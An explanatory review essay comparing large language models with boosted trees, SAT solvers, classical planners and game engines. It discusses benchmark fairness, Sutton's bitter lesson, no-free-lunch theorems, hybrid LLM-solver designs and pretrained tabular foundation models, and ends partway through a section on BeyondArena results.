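# Where large neural networks still lose to structured and search-based methods, and what this means for forecasts of AI progress

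## What is being compared, and what counts as losing

Large neural networks that learn from broad data, especially language models, have replaced specialised programs in translation, speech recognition and many other fields. In some fields they still do worse than older or narrower methods that have something about the problem built in, such as ensembles of decision trees, logic solvers, planning programs and game engines. These fields matter to forecasters because many forecasts treat AI progress as one smooth curve that every field eventually follows, whatever the system's design. If general networks stay behind in a field, or catch up only by using the older method, that is evidence about how far this assumption holds.

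Large neural networks can lose on tasks that look easier than ones they win. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised in 2026 to cover newer models) compares language models with classical planners on 360 planning problems, some of which need plans of more than a thousand steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them without tools, and the best classical planner solved 234. Sorting table rows into classes is a first-course exercise in statistics, but in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost to decades-old methods when it was given small tables with some rows labelled and had to label the rest.

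Whether either result counts as a win or a loss for neural networks in general depends on the competitors, what the testers measured and what help the model had.

### The contestants

A generic scaled learner is a large neural network trained on broad data, with no components designed for the specific task. Frontier language models are the main case. The same network that drafts emails also takes in a planning problem or a table as text and answers in text.

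A specialised network is a neural network built or pretrained for one kind of data or problem. One example is Google's TabFM, a tabular foundation model that is pretrained on synthetic tables and makes predictions on a new table by using its labelled rows as context. *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger system around it. TabFM cannot read column headings, so it treats a column of blood pressures the same way whether the heading is "blood pressure" or "X_17".

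Gradient-boosted trees come from statistics. A decision tree sends each row through a series of yes-or-no tests (is the flat larger than 80 square metres?) and gives a prediction at the end. One small tree is crude, so boosting adds many, each fitted to the errors left by those before it:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν · h_m(x)

Here F_{m−1} is the prediction so far, h_m is the new tree and ν is a small step size. Suppose the trees so far predict a price of 200,000 for a flat that sold for 250,000. The next tree is trained to predict the 50,000 difference. If it predicts that difference exactly and ν is 0.1, the predicted price rises to 205,000, and later trees are fitted to the remaining 45,000. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual implementations.

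A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. For example, "(a or b) and not a" is satisfied when a is false and b is true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, too many to check one at a time when n is large, so solvers deduce consequences that rule out many at once. Engineers use them to verify hardware and software. An SMT solver also handles numbers, arrays and other data types. For example, it can prove that no whole numbers satisfy x > 3, y > 2 and x + y = 5.

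A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a formally described start to a goal. *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem by six parts: a finite set of states, a known starting state, a set of goal states, the actions available in each state, a rule that fixes the result of each action, and the actions' costs. Nothing is random or hidden, so the definition covers delivering parcels by truck along known roads but not negotiating.

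Game engines such as the chess program Stockfish search through sequences of moves and replies. They score the positions where the search stops and choose the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent plays the strongest replies. Current versions of Stockfish use a small neural network for the scoring, so they are also hybrid systems.

A hybrid system combines a learned network with an explicit solver, a search procedure or a physical model. In one design from *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), a language model writes a function that scores states of a planning problem, and a conventional search uses those scores to choose which states to explore next.

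### Inductive bias and search

These methods use structure in two forms. One is inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learner prefer some patterns over others before it sees the data. Every learner has such assumptions, because infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of examples.

Tables show why a model's bias, meaning its built-in assumptions about data, matters. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) points out that shuffling a table's rows or columns doesn't change its meaning. The columns also mix numbers, categories and yes-or-no values. Boosted trees suit such data because they ignore column order and cope with abrupt jumps. A language model receives the table as a string of text, and its training on next-word prediction favours patterns in which order matters. Gorla and Puduppully acknowledge that a transformer, the network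 design behind language models, can in principle learn to do without the right bias. Image transformers did so with no built-in notion of which pixels are neighbours. A poor bias is therefore a handicap that enough suitable data may remove, but only experiments can show how much data that takes.

The other form is search: trying and comparing many candidates by an explicit procedure before answering. The algorithm A*, a standard in planning, gives each state it reaches a score

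f = g + h

where g is the cost of getting there and h estimates the cost still to come. It always continues from the state with the lowest f. If h never overestimates, the plan that A* returns is the cheapest possible. When a goal state comes up with total cost C, every unfinished route has a score of at least C, and its true final cost cannot be lower than its score. Language models also try and drop ideas in their written reasoning, sometimes at great length, which does some of the work of search. But no rule fixes what they try next, and no argument like the one for A* applies to the answer.

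### Three ways to lose

The most familiar way to lose is on quality. For a classifier that usually means accuracy, and for a planner coverage, the number of test problems it solves within its limits. Garnelo and Czarnecki put accuracy on a scale where 0 stands for always guessing the commonest class and 1 for the best conventional baseline; Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 0.42 over 11 datasets. Other fields use Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses. A contestant rated d points above another should win a share of their meetings equal to

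1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. Only differences within one pool of players or one benchmark mean anything. A rating of 1,800 on tables and one of 1,800 in chess have nothing to do with each other.

A method can also match or beat another's quality and still lose by needing more time, hardware or energy. In the planning test, for example, Corrêa and colleagues ran each planner on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, where it typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models they tested, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run, and it also solved fewer problems than any of the three planners. Few users would mind the extra hardware for a single hard problem, but it would matter to a warehouse that replans every minute.

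Finally, a method can lose by offering weaker guarantees. A method is sound if every answer it gives is correct, and complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists, given enough time. Under the SAT Competition's *Output Format*, a solver must answer "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". In the main track, it supports "satisfiable" with an assignment that anyone can check, and "unsatisfiable" with a proof file for a separate checking program. A language model that replies "there is no solution" may well be right, but unless it also writes a proof, the user has no proof to check. Some solvers can also prove that no better solution exists, and a 2026 competition page at CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, lists tracks that require a certificate of this.

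Katz and colleagues consider the objection that guarantees matter less if an unreliable generator can be paired with a reliable checker and retried until an answer passes. They reply that in many planning problems, valid plans are so rare among the candidates that the number of attempts becomes enormous. The objection is stronger when good answers are common, because if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts is 1/p, which is two when p is one half and a million when p is one in a million.

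A checker makes the combination sound, but a thousand failed attempts do not show that no plan exists. A checker also doesn't help much with optimality. Checking that a plan reaches its goal is quick, but confirming that no better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The objection therefore seems right for someone who needs a workable delivery route but wrong for someone who needs to know that a chip design contains no fault.

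Guarantees can also reduce performance. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered its solver Mallob in the 2026 SAT Competition both with and without live proof checking. The checked version did much worse overall, but it also used a different core solver, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

### Three test conditions

A language model can work alone, or it can run code and call other programs. A tester who reports that "a neural network" won may have tested a specialised network, which shares little with a language model beyond the basic technology. The result on tabular data differs among these three.

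Claude Opus 4.6 lost when it worked alone. Fu and colleagues ran the other conditions on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Its Elo scale gives 1,000 points to an untuned random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had six hours per dataset.

| Contestant | Condition | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1360 |
| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1420 |
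| Gemini 3.8 Flash, training any models except TabFM | language model with tools | 1469 |
| TabFM | specialised network | 1785 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, preparing data for TabFM | language model with a specialised network as its tool | 1980 |

Language models lose to boosted trees on tabular data when they work alone, but not when they have a code interpreter. The model in the third row, however, got its score by training LightGBM, CatBoost, random forests and neural networks and blending their predictions, so trees still did much of the predicting. TabFM, which involves no language model, leads tuned XGBoost by 425 points, or roughly 92 wins in 100. The rows of the table are comparable with one another, but Claude's result comes from different datasets and a different model, so the difference between "alone" and "with tools" is not a measured effect.

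Even tests of a model "alone" differ. Garnelo and Czarnecki supplied dozens to hundreds of numeric rows. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) covers 20 scientific and engineering datasets with at most 100 examples each, and links the data efficiency of language models to meaningful column names. A column named "blood pressure" lets a language model use what it learned in training, which a tree cannot do. But *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that boosted trees overtake language models as labelled examples accumulate, and with much less computation.

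### What makes a comparison fair

Most learning methods' scores depend on how much effort goes into tuning their settings. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) gave nearly every method one default configuration and 200 random ones, with up to an hour for each configuration on each training split. Boosted trees remained strong, but with tuning and with several configurations of the same method averaged, the best neural networks matched or beat them. A researcher could probably have made either trees or neural networks come out ahead by tuning only that side.

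A comparison should also state its limits on time and memory. The SAT Competition gives solvers 5,000 seconds and 32 GB per problem in its main track, and ranks them by a score that counts an unsolved problem as twice the time limit (*Competition Tracks*). A solver that solves one problem in 100 seconds and fails on another averages (100 + 10,000) / 2 = 5,050. Where methods trade accuracy for speed, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) requires a comparison at equal accuracy or equal runtime. A numerical solver for fluid flow can run orders of magnitude faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one, so comparing a quick, less accurate network with the solver's finest setting can exaggerate the network's advantage. The planning test in the opening does not meet this standard. The planners had 30 minutes on modest hardware and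 the language models had data centres, so the result does not show what the planners would have solved with comparable resources.

The problems must also be new to every method being compared, which is hard to arrange when a method has learned from much of the internet. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for prior knowledge by removing every row of one class from the examples and then having each method classify those rows. A method that learns only from the examples has never seen the missing label and must score zero, as all eight conventional baselines did. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on two famous datasets, iris and breast cancer, which it must have known from training. Corrêa and colleagues generated new planning problems to avoid this. Solver developers can also overfit to old problems, and under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT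 solvers*, each main-track team must submit 20 problems that no earlier competition has used.

Weak baselines spoil more comparisons than any of these problems. McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 articles that claimed machine learning beat a standard numerical solver on fluid-related equations, and judged that 60 had used a weak baseline. When they reran ten results against stronger solvers, the solver won seven. Sometimes the missing baseline is trivial. Gorla and Puduppully re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model with extra training on tables, which predicted strokes with 94.9% accuracy on one dataset. Always predicting the more common outcome gives the same accuracy. On a Sudoku benchmark in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (2026), a program that enforces the rules and the given clues scores 100 without a model, the same as every model in the comparison.

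An outdated language model is also a weak baseline, and models become outdated within months. In *VRLLM* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was substantially better than earlier frontier models at classifying table rows without being given examples, but fine-grained predictions still required task-specific training.

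## Three views of what the exceptions mean

Even a fair comparison doesn't show why a language model lost or how long the result will last. Researchers have offered three broad answers. Some expect more computation to wipe out any advantage from built-in structure. Others hold that general learners don't reliably pick up the structure of certain problems, so somebody has to build it in. Still others think the contest matters little, because a language model can call a solver or write one. The third view is compatible with either of the others, since it is more about how people should use language models than what the models could eventually do alone.

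### Scale overtakes structure

The best-known statement of this view comes from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The essay is short and argues from history, in four steps:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into programs.
2. Doing so always helps at first.
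3. Later it stops helping, and may even hold up further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computation. Available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a somewhat longer period it grows enormously, and methods that can use it pull ahead. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to write human understanding of chess into their programs. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

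Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and the chess and Go examples both depend on search. A SAT solver is also a general method by his standard, because it contains no knowledge specific to microchips or delivery lorries, accepts any formula, and uses extra time to rule out more assignments. Boosted trees are general too, since they learn from any table. When either beats a language model, one general method has beaten another, so the result is not simply a counterexample to Sutton's argument.

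In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton wanted sophisticated algorithms, provided that they scale with computation, so the lesson does not favour crude methods either. Solvers illustrate this. A program that checked assignments one by one could handle only one more variable each time its computing budget doubled, so the solver's deductions are what make a bigger budget useful.

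A real counterexample would be a field where methods built on detailed human knowledge kept beating general ones, even as the computation available to the general methods grew by orders of magnitude. Classical planning comes closer to this than SAT solving, because a person usually has to write down every action with its conditions and effects. But those descriptions only define the problem, and the planner still finds the solution by general search.

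The lesson is hard to test because "in the long run" gives no date, so a believer can always say that a remaining gap will close later. A testable version would have to name a field and an amount of computation. For example, if language models trained with a hundred times more computation closed none of the gap to solvers on new problems, that would count against the lesson in that field.

Forecasters also tend to use a stronger claim than Sutton's history supports. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. Expecting language models to catch up everywhere requires something like the hard reading. Rogers adds that language models don't fit the soft reading neatly, because they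 depend on text that people wrote. While a Go program can generate as many games as its computing budget allows, a language model can generate more examples of what a summary looks like but not the facts that belong in one.

Sutton shares this doubt. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Patel asked him whether language models follow the bitter lesson. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the lesson. Patel objected that reinforcement learning on top of a language model already gives it a goal, and that a model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He asked why researchers shouldn't start from a language model and add experience. Sutton saw nothing wrong with that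 in principle, but thought that in practice people who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

Sutton's reply about mathematics matters more here. He said mathematics is closer to ordinary planning than to learning about the physical world, because a program that has the rules only needs to work out their consequences. Logic puzzles, classical planning and chess also come with complete rules, so his main complaint, that language models don't learn from what happens to them, hardly applies in the fields where solvers, planners and engines are strongest. It applies more to a robot that must discover how its motors wear.

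According to Sequoia Capital, by 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they scaled enormously by absorbing the internet but are then limited by its finite size. He has a stake in this view, having co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. But he also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one period of 70 years and need not hold for the next 70, so forecasters who treat it as a law go further than he does.

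### Some problems need built-in structure

The opposing view often starts from a theorem. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, reviews a family of results that David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. One of them concerns search. Let X be a finite set of candidates, and let a function f give each candidate a score from a finite set Y. An algorithm A looks up the scores of m different candidates, and may use the scores it has already seen to choose the next one. Let Φ measure how good the m scores are, for instance by taking the best of them. Then for any two algorithms A and B,

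Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs over every possible function from X to Y. If all these functions are equally likely, no algorithm does better on average than any other, including one that picks candidates at random.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*, each with a score of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. An algorithm checks *a* and finds a 1. Four functions remain, and *b* scores 1 in two of them, as does *c*. Whichever candidate the algorithm checks next, its chance of finding another 1 is one half, because the score of *a* gives no information about the other two.

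Wolpert proves a similar result for learning from examples. It applies to predictions for cases outside the training data, under some common conditions on how one measures error. Statisticians often choose between methods by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data and keep the method that predicts it best. Wolpert's result implies that keeping the method that predicts it worst does equally well, averaged over all possible target functions.

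Nobody concludes from this that statisticians should keep the worst method, and Wolpert doesn't believe that all problems are equally likely. He uses the uniform average as a tool for finding out what an algorithm's success depends on. The answer is a sum over problems:

P(φ | A, m) = Σ_f P(f) · D_A(f)

The left side is the probability that algorithm A reaches performance φ after m steps. P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, and D_A(f) is the probability that A reaches φ on that problem. P(f) depends only on the world and D_A(f) only on the algorithm, so an algorithm does well to the extent that D_A(f) is high for the problems where P(f) is high.

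Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of equally likely functions, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the scores among the candidates in any way always gives a function in the set. Route planning doesn't meet this condition. If you swap the lengths of two routes through fifty cities and leave all other routes as they were, usually no map will fit the new lengths. Igel and Toussaint think classes of practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

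But breaking the tie isn't enough to show which algorithm to use. Wolpert stresses that the real distribution of problems might just as well favour a rival, and he proves a second theorem in which the algorithms tie again when their performance is averaged over all distributions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that neural networks have an advantage because the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and the networks' biases suit it. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but almost certainly not the results of a million coin flips. Wolpert had already answered earlier arguments like this by pointing out that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems will turn up. That seems right,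 but the assumption may also be true of the world, in which case the networks' advantage is real.

The theorem therefore gives the structure view less support than people sometimes suppose. It shows that a learner's bias has to fit its problems, but not whether a designer has to build that bias in. It also gives no reason to think that decision trees suit tabular data better than transformers do.

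Other advocates of structure argue from what language models get wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) is the central text on planning. Its argument from principle is that a language model spends the same time on each next word, however hard the question. It can take arbitrarily long to determine whether a set of logical statements implies another, so a system that answers yes or no in constant time can't be working it out.

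This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can write out intermediate steps and so spend more time on harder questions. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that prompting a model to write out steps changes the question. They also report that such prompting was largely ineffective in their planning tests. That finding was fair for the models of early 2024, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning will never help.

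Kambhampati and colleagues' experiments were more convincing at the time. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. In Blocksworld, a task of rearranging stacks of blocks, the best model they list, Claude 3 Opus, solved 356 of 600 problems without an example plan in the prompt. When they replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading ones, which makes no difference to a classical planner, Claude 3 Opus solved none. They concluded that the models were mostly recalling plans that resembled ones in their training data.

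GPT-4 was as bad at judging proposed solutions to graph colouring problems as at producing them. These problems require colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, its results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them.

Kambhampati and colleagues still wanted to use language models. In their LLM-Modulo design, a language model proposes a plan and critics examine it. "Hard" critics test correctness. One of them, a program called VAL, checks each step of the plan against a formal description of the problem. "Soft" critics judge qualities such as style, and may be language models too. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until the plan passes every hard critic. People help write the formal description and clarify the goal, but take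 no part in the loop.

With up to 15 rounds of criticism, success rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a parcel-delivery domain. With misleading names, success reached only about 10%. Like any reliable checker, the hard critics ensure that any plan the system accepts is correct, but not that it will find a plan whenever one exists. Kambhampati and colleagues also concede that where a conventional planner can solve the problem, it may be orders of magnitude more efficient. They recommend their design for messier problems that don't fit a planner's input language.

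"LLMs can't plan" implies that language models working alone will keep failing on new planning problems, whatever their size. Corrêa and colleagues have since shown that this is false for frontier models, so the title of the 2024 paper no longer holds as a general statement about language models. Two parts of the argument have held up better. Misleading names still hurt performance, at least for GPT-5 in 2025, and a language model's plan still needs an outside check before anyone can rely on it. Kambhampati (2026) again discussed verifiers in a July workshop talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, and also covered the written reasoning of newer models.

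### Models can leave the work to solvers

Jendrik Seipp co-authored the study that found frontier models rivalling the best planners, yet he advises against using them as planners in most cases. In the abstract of his June talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), he acknowledges that language models now beat the strongest classical planners in several benchmark domains. He recommends having a language model build parts of a planner instead, which he describes as faster, cheaper and much less energy-intensive. If built carefully, such a planner can keep the guarantees of classical planning, such as optimal plans and a limit on running time.

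Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Planning in the LLM Era*. They distinguish between using a language model at inference time, to solve a particular problem, and using it at construction time, to write a program that solves a whole family of problems. Once written, the program can solve new problems without the model, which would otherwise have to plan each one from scratch.

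Simple arithmetic shows when this pays. Suppose a direct answer from the model costs c, building a planner costs C, and running that planner costs s per problem. Building is cheaper once the number of problems exceeds

C / (c − s)

If a planner costs $40 to build and almost nothing to run, and a direct answer costs 50 cents, the planner becomes cheaper after about 80 problems. A warehouse that replans every minute reaches that point in 80 minutes, but for someone planning one house move, the direct answer is cheaper.

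Katz and colleagues also explain why some earlier combinations disappointed them. Researchers had put a language model inside a search procedure and asked it at each step which states could come next and whether the goal had been reached. Planning problems can have enormous numbers of states and each call to the model is slow, so the researchers limited how widely or deeply the search could go, and the methods lost soundness and completeness. LLM-Modulo keeps soundness through its critics, but it also calls the model again for every new problem.

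Katz and colleagues describe three ways to use the model when building a solver rather than when running it. The model can write the code that a search needs, such as a function that lists the possible next states. It can translate a description in ordinary language into PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, for an existing planner to solve. Or it can write a policy, a program that chooses actions directly for every problem of a given kind.

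Each of these moves the risk of error to a different place. If a model writes a formal description of a delivery problem and forgets that lorries have limited capacity, a sound and optimal planner will return the best plan for the wrong problem. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that most translation systems check the form of a description but rarely catch faults such as a missing condition. Real-world tasks are also hard to describe formally. An agent that has to pay "all" of someone's friends through an app doesn't know in advance how many friends there are, and classical PDDL has no good way to express such a goal. Policies handle such goals more easily, but in some domains the strategies that models proposed were wrong.

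Outside planning, the engineer Brooker (2025) makes a similar case for combining language models with SMT solvers. He considers language models more powerful, dependable and efficient as components of a carefully designed system than on their own. He also raises an objection based on the bitter lesson, in which Sutton expects computation to overtake careful human design. The objection has less force when the model designs the system, as in Seipp's proposal, because better models should then design better systems.

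If this view is right, language models with solvers should beat both models alone and solvers alone on problems stated in ordinary language, and the solver should still do a large share of the computing. The view would be wrong if models alone became so reliable and cheap to run that calling a solver no longer saved anything, and solvers fell out of use. It would also be wrong if language models remained so poor at stating problems formally that a human expert with a solver kept beating a model with the same solver.

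### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over whether the gaps close with scale. On the scale view, they should shrink as general learners get more computation, even if nobody adds anything specific to the field. On the structure view, some should stop shrinking. The planning results favour the scale view on the number of problems solved, but they don't settle whether the gaps in efficiency or guarantees will close. Solvers also improve, so a language model has to improve faster than they do to catch up.

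Researchers also disagree about what causes the gaps. A language model might lose because its biases suit text better than tables, because it has seen too few problems of the right kind, or because it doesn't search systematically. These explanations call for different remedies, and experiments can distinguish them where a score alone can't. If renaming the actions in a planning problem ruins a model's performance, it was relying on familiar words. If further training on similar problems removes the gap, the model had too little training data. If neither renaming nor further training changes performance much but adding an explicit search does, the lack of search is the more likely cause.

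Credit is harder to assign when a model uses a solver. On TabArena, Gemini 3.8 Flash overtook tuned boosted trees partly by training boosted trees itself. A supporter of the scale view can point out that a general model chose the methods and combined them without a human statistician. Supporters of neurosymbolic systems, such as Marcus, consider a language model that runs a solver to be a neurosymbolic system already, and credit its success partly to the rules inside the solver. Testing the system with a much weaker language model, and then with a basic solver, gives a better answer than arguing over the label. If the system does almost as well after one part is replaced, the credit belongs mainly to the other part.

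Finally, whether these exceptions should change a forecast depends on what is being forecast. They matter little for predicting what an AI system with every available tool will be able to do in a field that already has a good solver, since the system can use that solver. They matter more for extrapolating from those fields to ones without a solver. For example, anyone can give a language model a chess engine, but there is no comparable engine for negotiation, so a forecast of how well AI will negotiate depends much more on what the model can do by itself.

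## Predicting from tables: boosted trees against neural networks

Predictions from tables once provided some of the best evidence for the structure view. Banks, hospitals and factories keep much of their data in rows and columns, and for years experts usually recommended boosted trees for predicting one column from the others. By autumn 2026, neural networks had overtaken trees on most small and medium-sized tables. But these were specialised networks rather than language models, and older methods still did better on some kinds of table.

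### How boosting fits a table

Suppose someone wants to predict how many bicycles a hire station will rent out in a day, using records of four days. Boosting starts by predicting the average, 60, for every day. Each round then fits a new tree to the residuals, which are the actual hires minus the predictions so far, and adds the tree's output multiplied by the step size ν. In this example, ν is 0.5 and each tree splits the data only once.

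| Temperature | Rain | Hires | Start | Residual | After tree 1 | Residual | After tree 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | no | 50 | 60 | −10 | 45 | +5 | 55 | −5 |
| 9 °C | yes | 10 | 60 | −50 | 45 | −35 | 35 | −25 |
| 22 °C | no | 110 | 60 | +50 | 75 | +35 | 85 | +25 |
| 25 °C | yes | 70 | 60 | +10 | 75 | −5 | 65 | +5 |

In the first round, the algorithm tries every possible question and keeps the one that leaves the smallest squared errors, in this case "is it warmer than 15 °C?" The residuals average −30 on the two cold days and +30 on the two warm ones, so the tree predicts those values. The algorithm adds half of the tree's output to the current predictions, which become 45 for the cold days and 75 for the warm ones.

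The first tree has accounted for part of the temperature effect, so splitting on rain now reduces the error more. The new residuals average +20 on dry days and −20 on wet ones, and the second tree raises the dry-day predictions by 10 and lowers the wet-day predictions by 10. The sum of the squared residuals falls from 5,200 to 2,500 after the first tree and to 1,300 after the second. Real models use hundreds or thousands of deeper trees and smaller steps, and tuning them mostly means choosing the number of trees, their depth and the step size.

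The word "gradient" comes from calculus. If the error on a row with true value y is ½(y − F)², its derivative with respect to the prediction F is −(y − F). The residual, y − F, is the negative of this derivative, so it points in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For other measures of error, such as those for classification, the algorithm fits each tree to the corresponding negative derivative.

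Each question in a tree compares one column with one threshold, so converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change its predictions. A column of random numbers seldom gives the best question, so the trees rarely use it. Thresholds also let trees fit abrupt jumps in the outcome.

### Why trees used to win

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tied the success of trees to properties like these. They compared tree ensembles with several neural networks on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows in the main test. The trees performed better even after a long search for good network settings. They then altered the data to find out why, and gave three reasons.

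One reason the trees did better was that the target in real tables often depends on the columns in an irregular way. Smoothing the training targets, by averaging each one with those of similar rows, made the trees much less accurate but hardly changed the networks' accuracy. The networks had apparently not learned the irregular part.

Another explanation was that tables contain many uninformative columns. Removing the least useful ones narrowed the gap between trees and plain networks, and adding columns of noise widened it.

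The last reason trees do better is that a plain network can't exploit the fact that each column of an ordinary table means something by itself. The network learns equally well if the table is rotated, which means replacing its columns with mixtures, such as 0.8 × temperature + 0.6 × rainfall and 0.8 × rainfall − 0.6 × temperature, that leave the distances between rows unchanged. Rotation makes no difference because the network's first layer mixes the columns anyway. When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated the data, the trees fell behind the networks.

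All the networks in that study learned each table from scratch. The reasons concern the inductive bias of those networks, and leave open whether a network could acquire a better one. Part of the gap closed without pretraining. RealMLP and TabM, which also learn from scratch, were among the networks that had caught up with boosted trees on TabArena by mid-2025. Erickson and colleagues chose the benchmark's datasets from 1,053 candidates and carried out about 25 million runs.

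### Pretraining on synthetic tables

A tabular foundation model learns in advance how to predict from tables in general. Léo Grinsztajn, who led the 2022 study, is also the first author of a report on one such model from the company Prior Labs, Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026), *TabPFN-3*. The training tables are synthetic, and a program makes each one in four steps:

1. It draws a random diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.
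2. It gives each variable a random formula that computes its value from the variables pointing to it, or from random noise if there are none.
3. It runs the formulas once per row, keeps some variables as columns and picks another as the target. It may also turn numbers into categories and delete cells to imitate missing data.
4. It hides the target in some rows, and the network has to predict it from the rows that still have their labels.

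Neuralk-AI's research team (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, gives the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ) = E[ −log q_θ(y* | x*, D) ]

D is the set of labelled rows, x* is a row whose label is hidden, and y* is that label. q_θ is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the right label, and E averages over the synthetic tables. A network that gives the right label a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Memorising old tables doesn't help, because the program keeps producing new ones. The loss falls only if the network gets better at predicting labels from whatever labelled rows it receives.

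A perfect network would return

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where φ is one process that could have generated the table. In words, it would average the predictions of all the processes that the program can produce, and give more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic range of processes, so the network approximates it.

When a user supplies a real table, TabPFN-3 predicts in one pass, without further training or tuning. For classification, it compresses each row into a list of numbers, compares each new row with the labelled ones, and returns a weighted average of their labels. If three labelled rows get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and their labels are yes, yes and no, the predicted probability of yes is 0.8.

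Pretraining these models takes a lot of compute. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training curriculum for Google's model that starts with tables of 2,048 rows and doubles their length until they reach 16,384.

Much of the bias comes from the program that generates the tables. The developers of one model, TabICL, used ensembles of decision trees to compute some of the synthetic variables, so that the network would train on the abrupt jumps that trees handle well. Neuralk-AI's team tested ten pretrained networks on tables built to expose weaknesses. When the team added 500 columns of noise, no network lost more than 4.3% of its accuracy, measured relative to the best possible. The networks' scores differed more when the target alternated rapidly between two classes. Neuralk-AI's Seldon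 reached 91.7%, close to the best possible 94.5%, but TabICLv2 scored 50%, no better than chance.

These results suggest that the newest networks have largely overcome two of the three weaknesses from 2022, although Neuralk-AI designed the tests and did not run trees on them. The networks still depend on real tables resembling the synthetic ones, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Larger and less tidy tables

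Most benchmarks hold back a random sample of rows for testing. This suits independent and identically distributed (IID) data, where new cases resemble the old ones. But a hospital group may need predictions for next year's patients, which calls for holding back later rows (a temporal split). If it needs predictions for a hospital that has supplied no data yet, the test should hold back whole hospitals (a grouped split).

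Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, built BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes all three kinds of split. They examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, each with between 100 and a million training rows. They ran 11 models: three pretrained networks, five kinds of tree ensemble, the from-scratch networks RealMLP and TabM, and a linear model. They ran the pretrained networks without tuning. For the others, they also tried 25 random configurations and blended the results.

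At least one pretrained network significantly beat every other kind of model on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. The pretrained networks were strongest on small tables with random splits. On 42 datasets, mostly large or grouped ones, they clearly lost to boosted trees and to the two networks trained from scratch.

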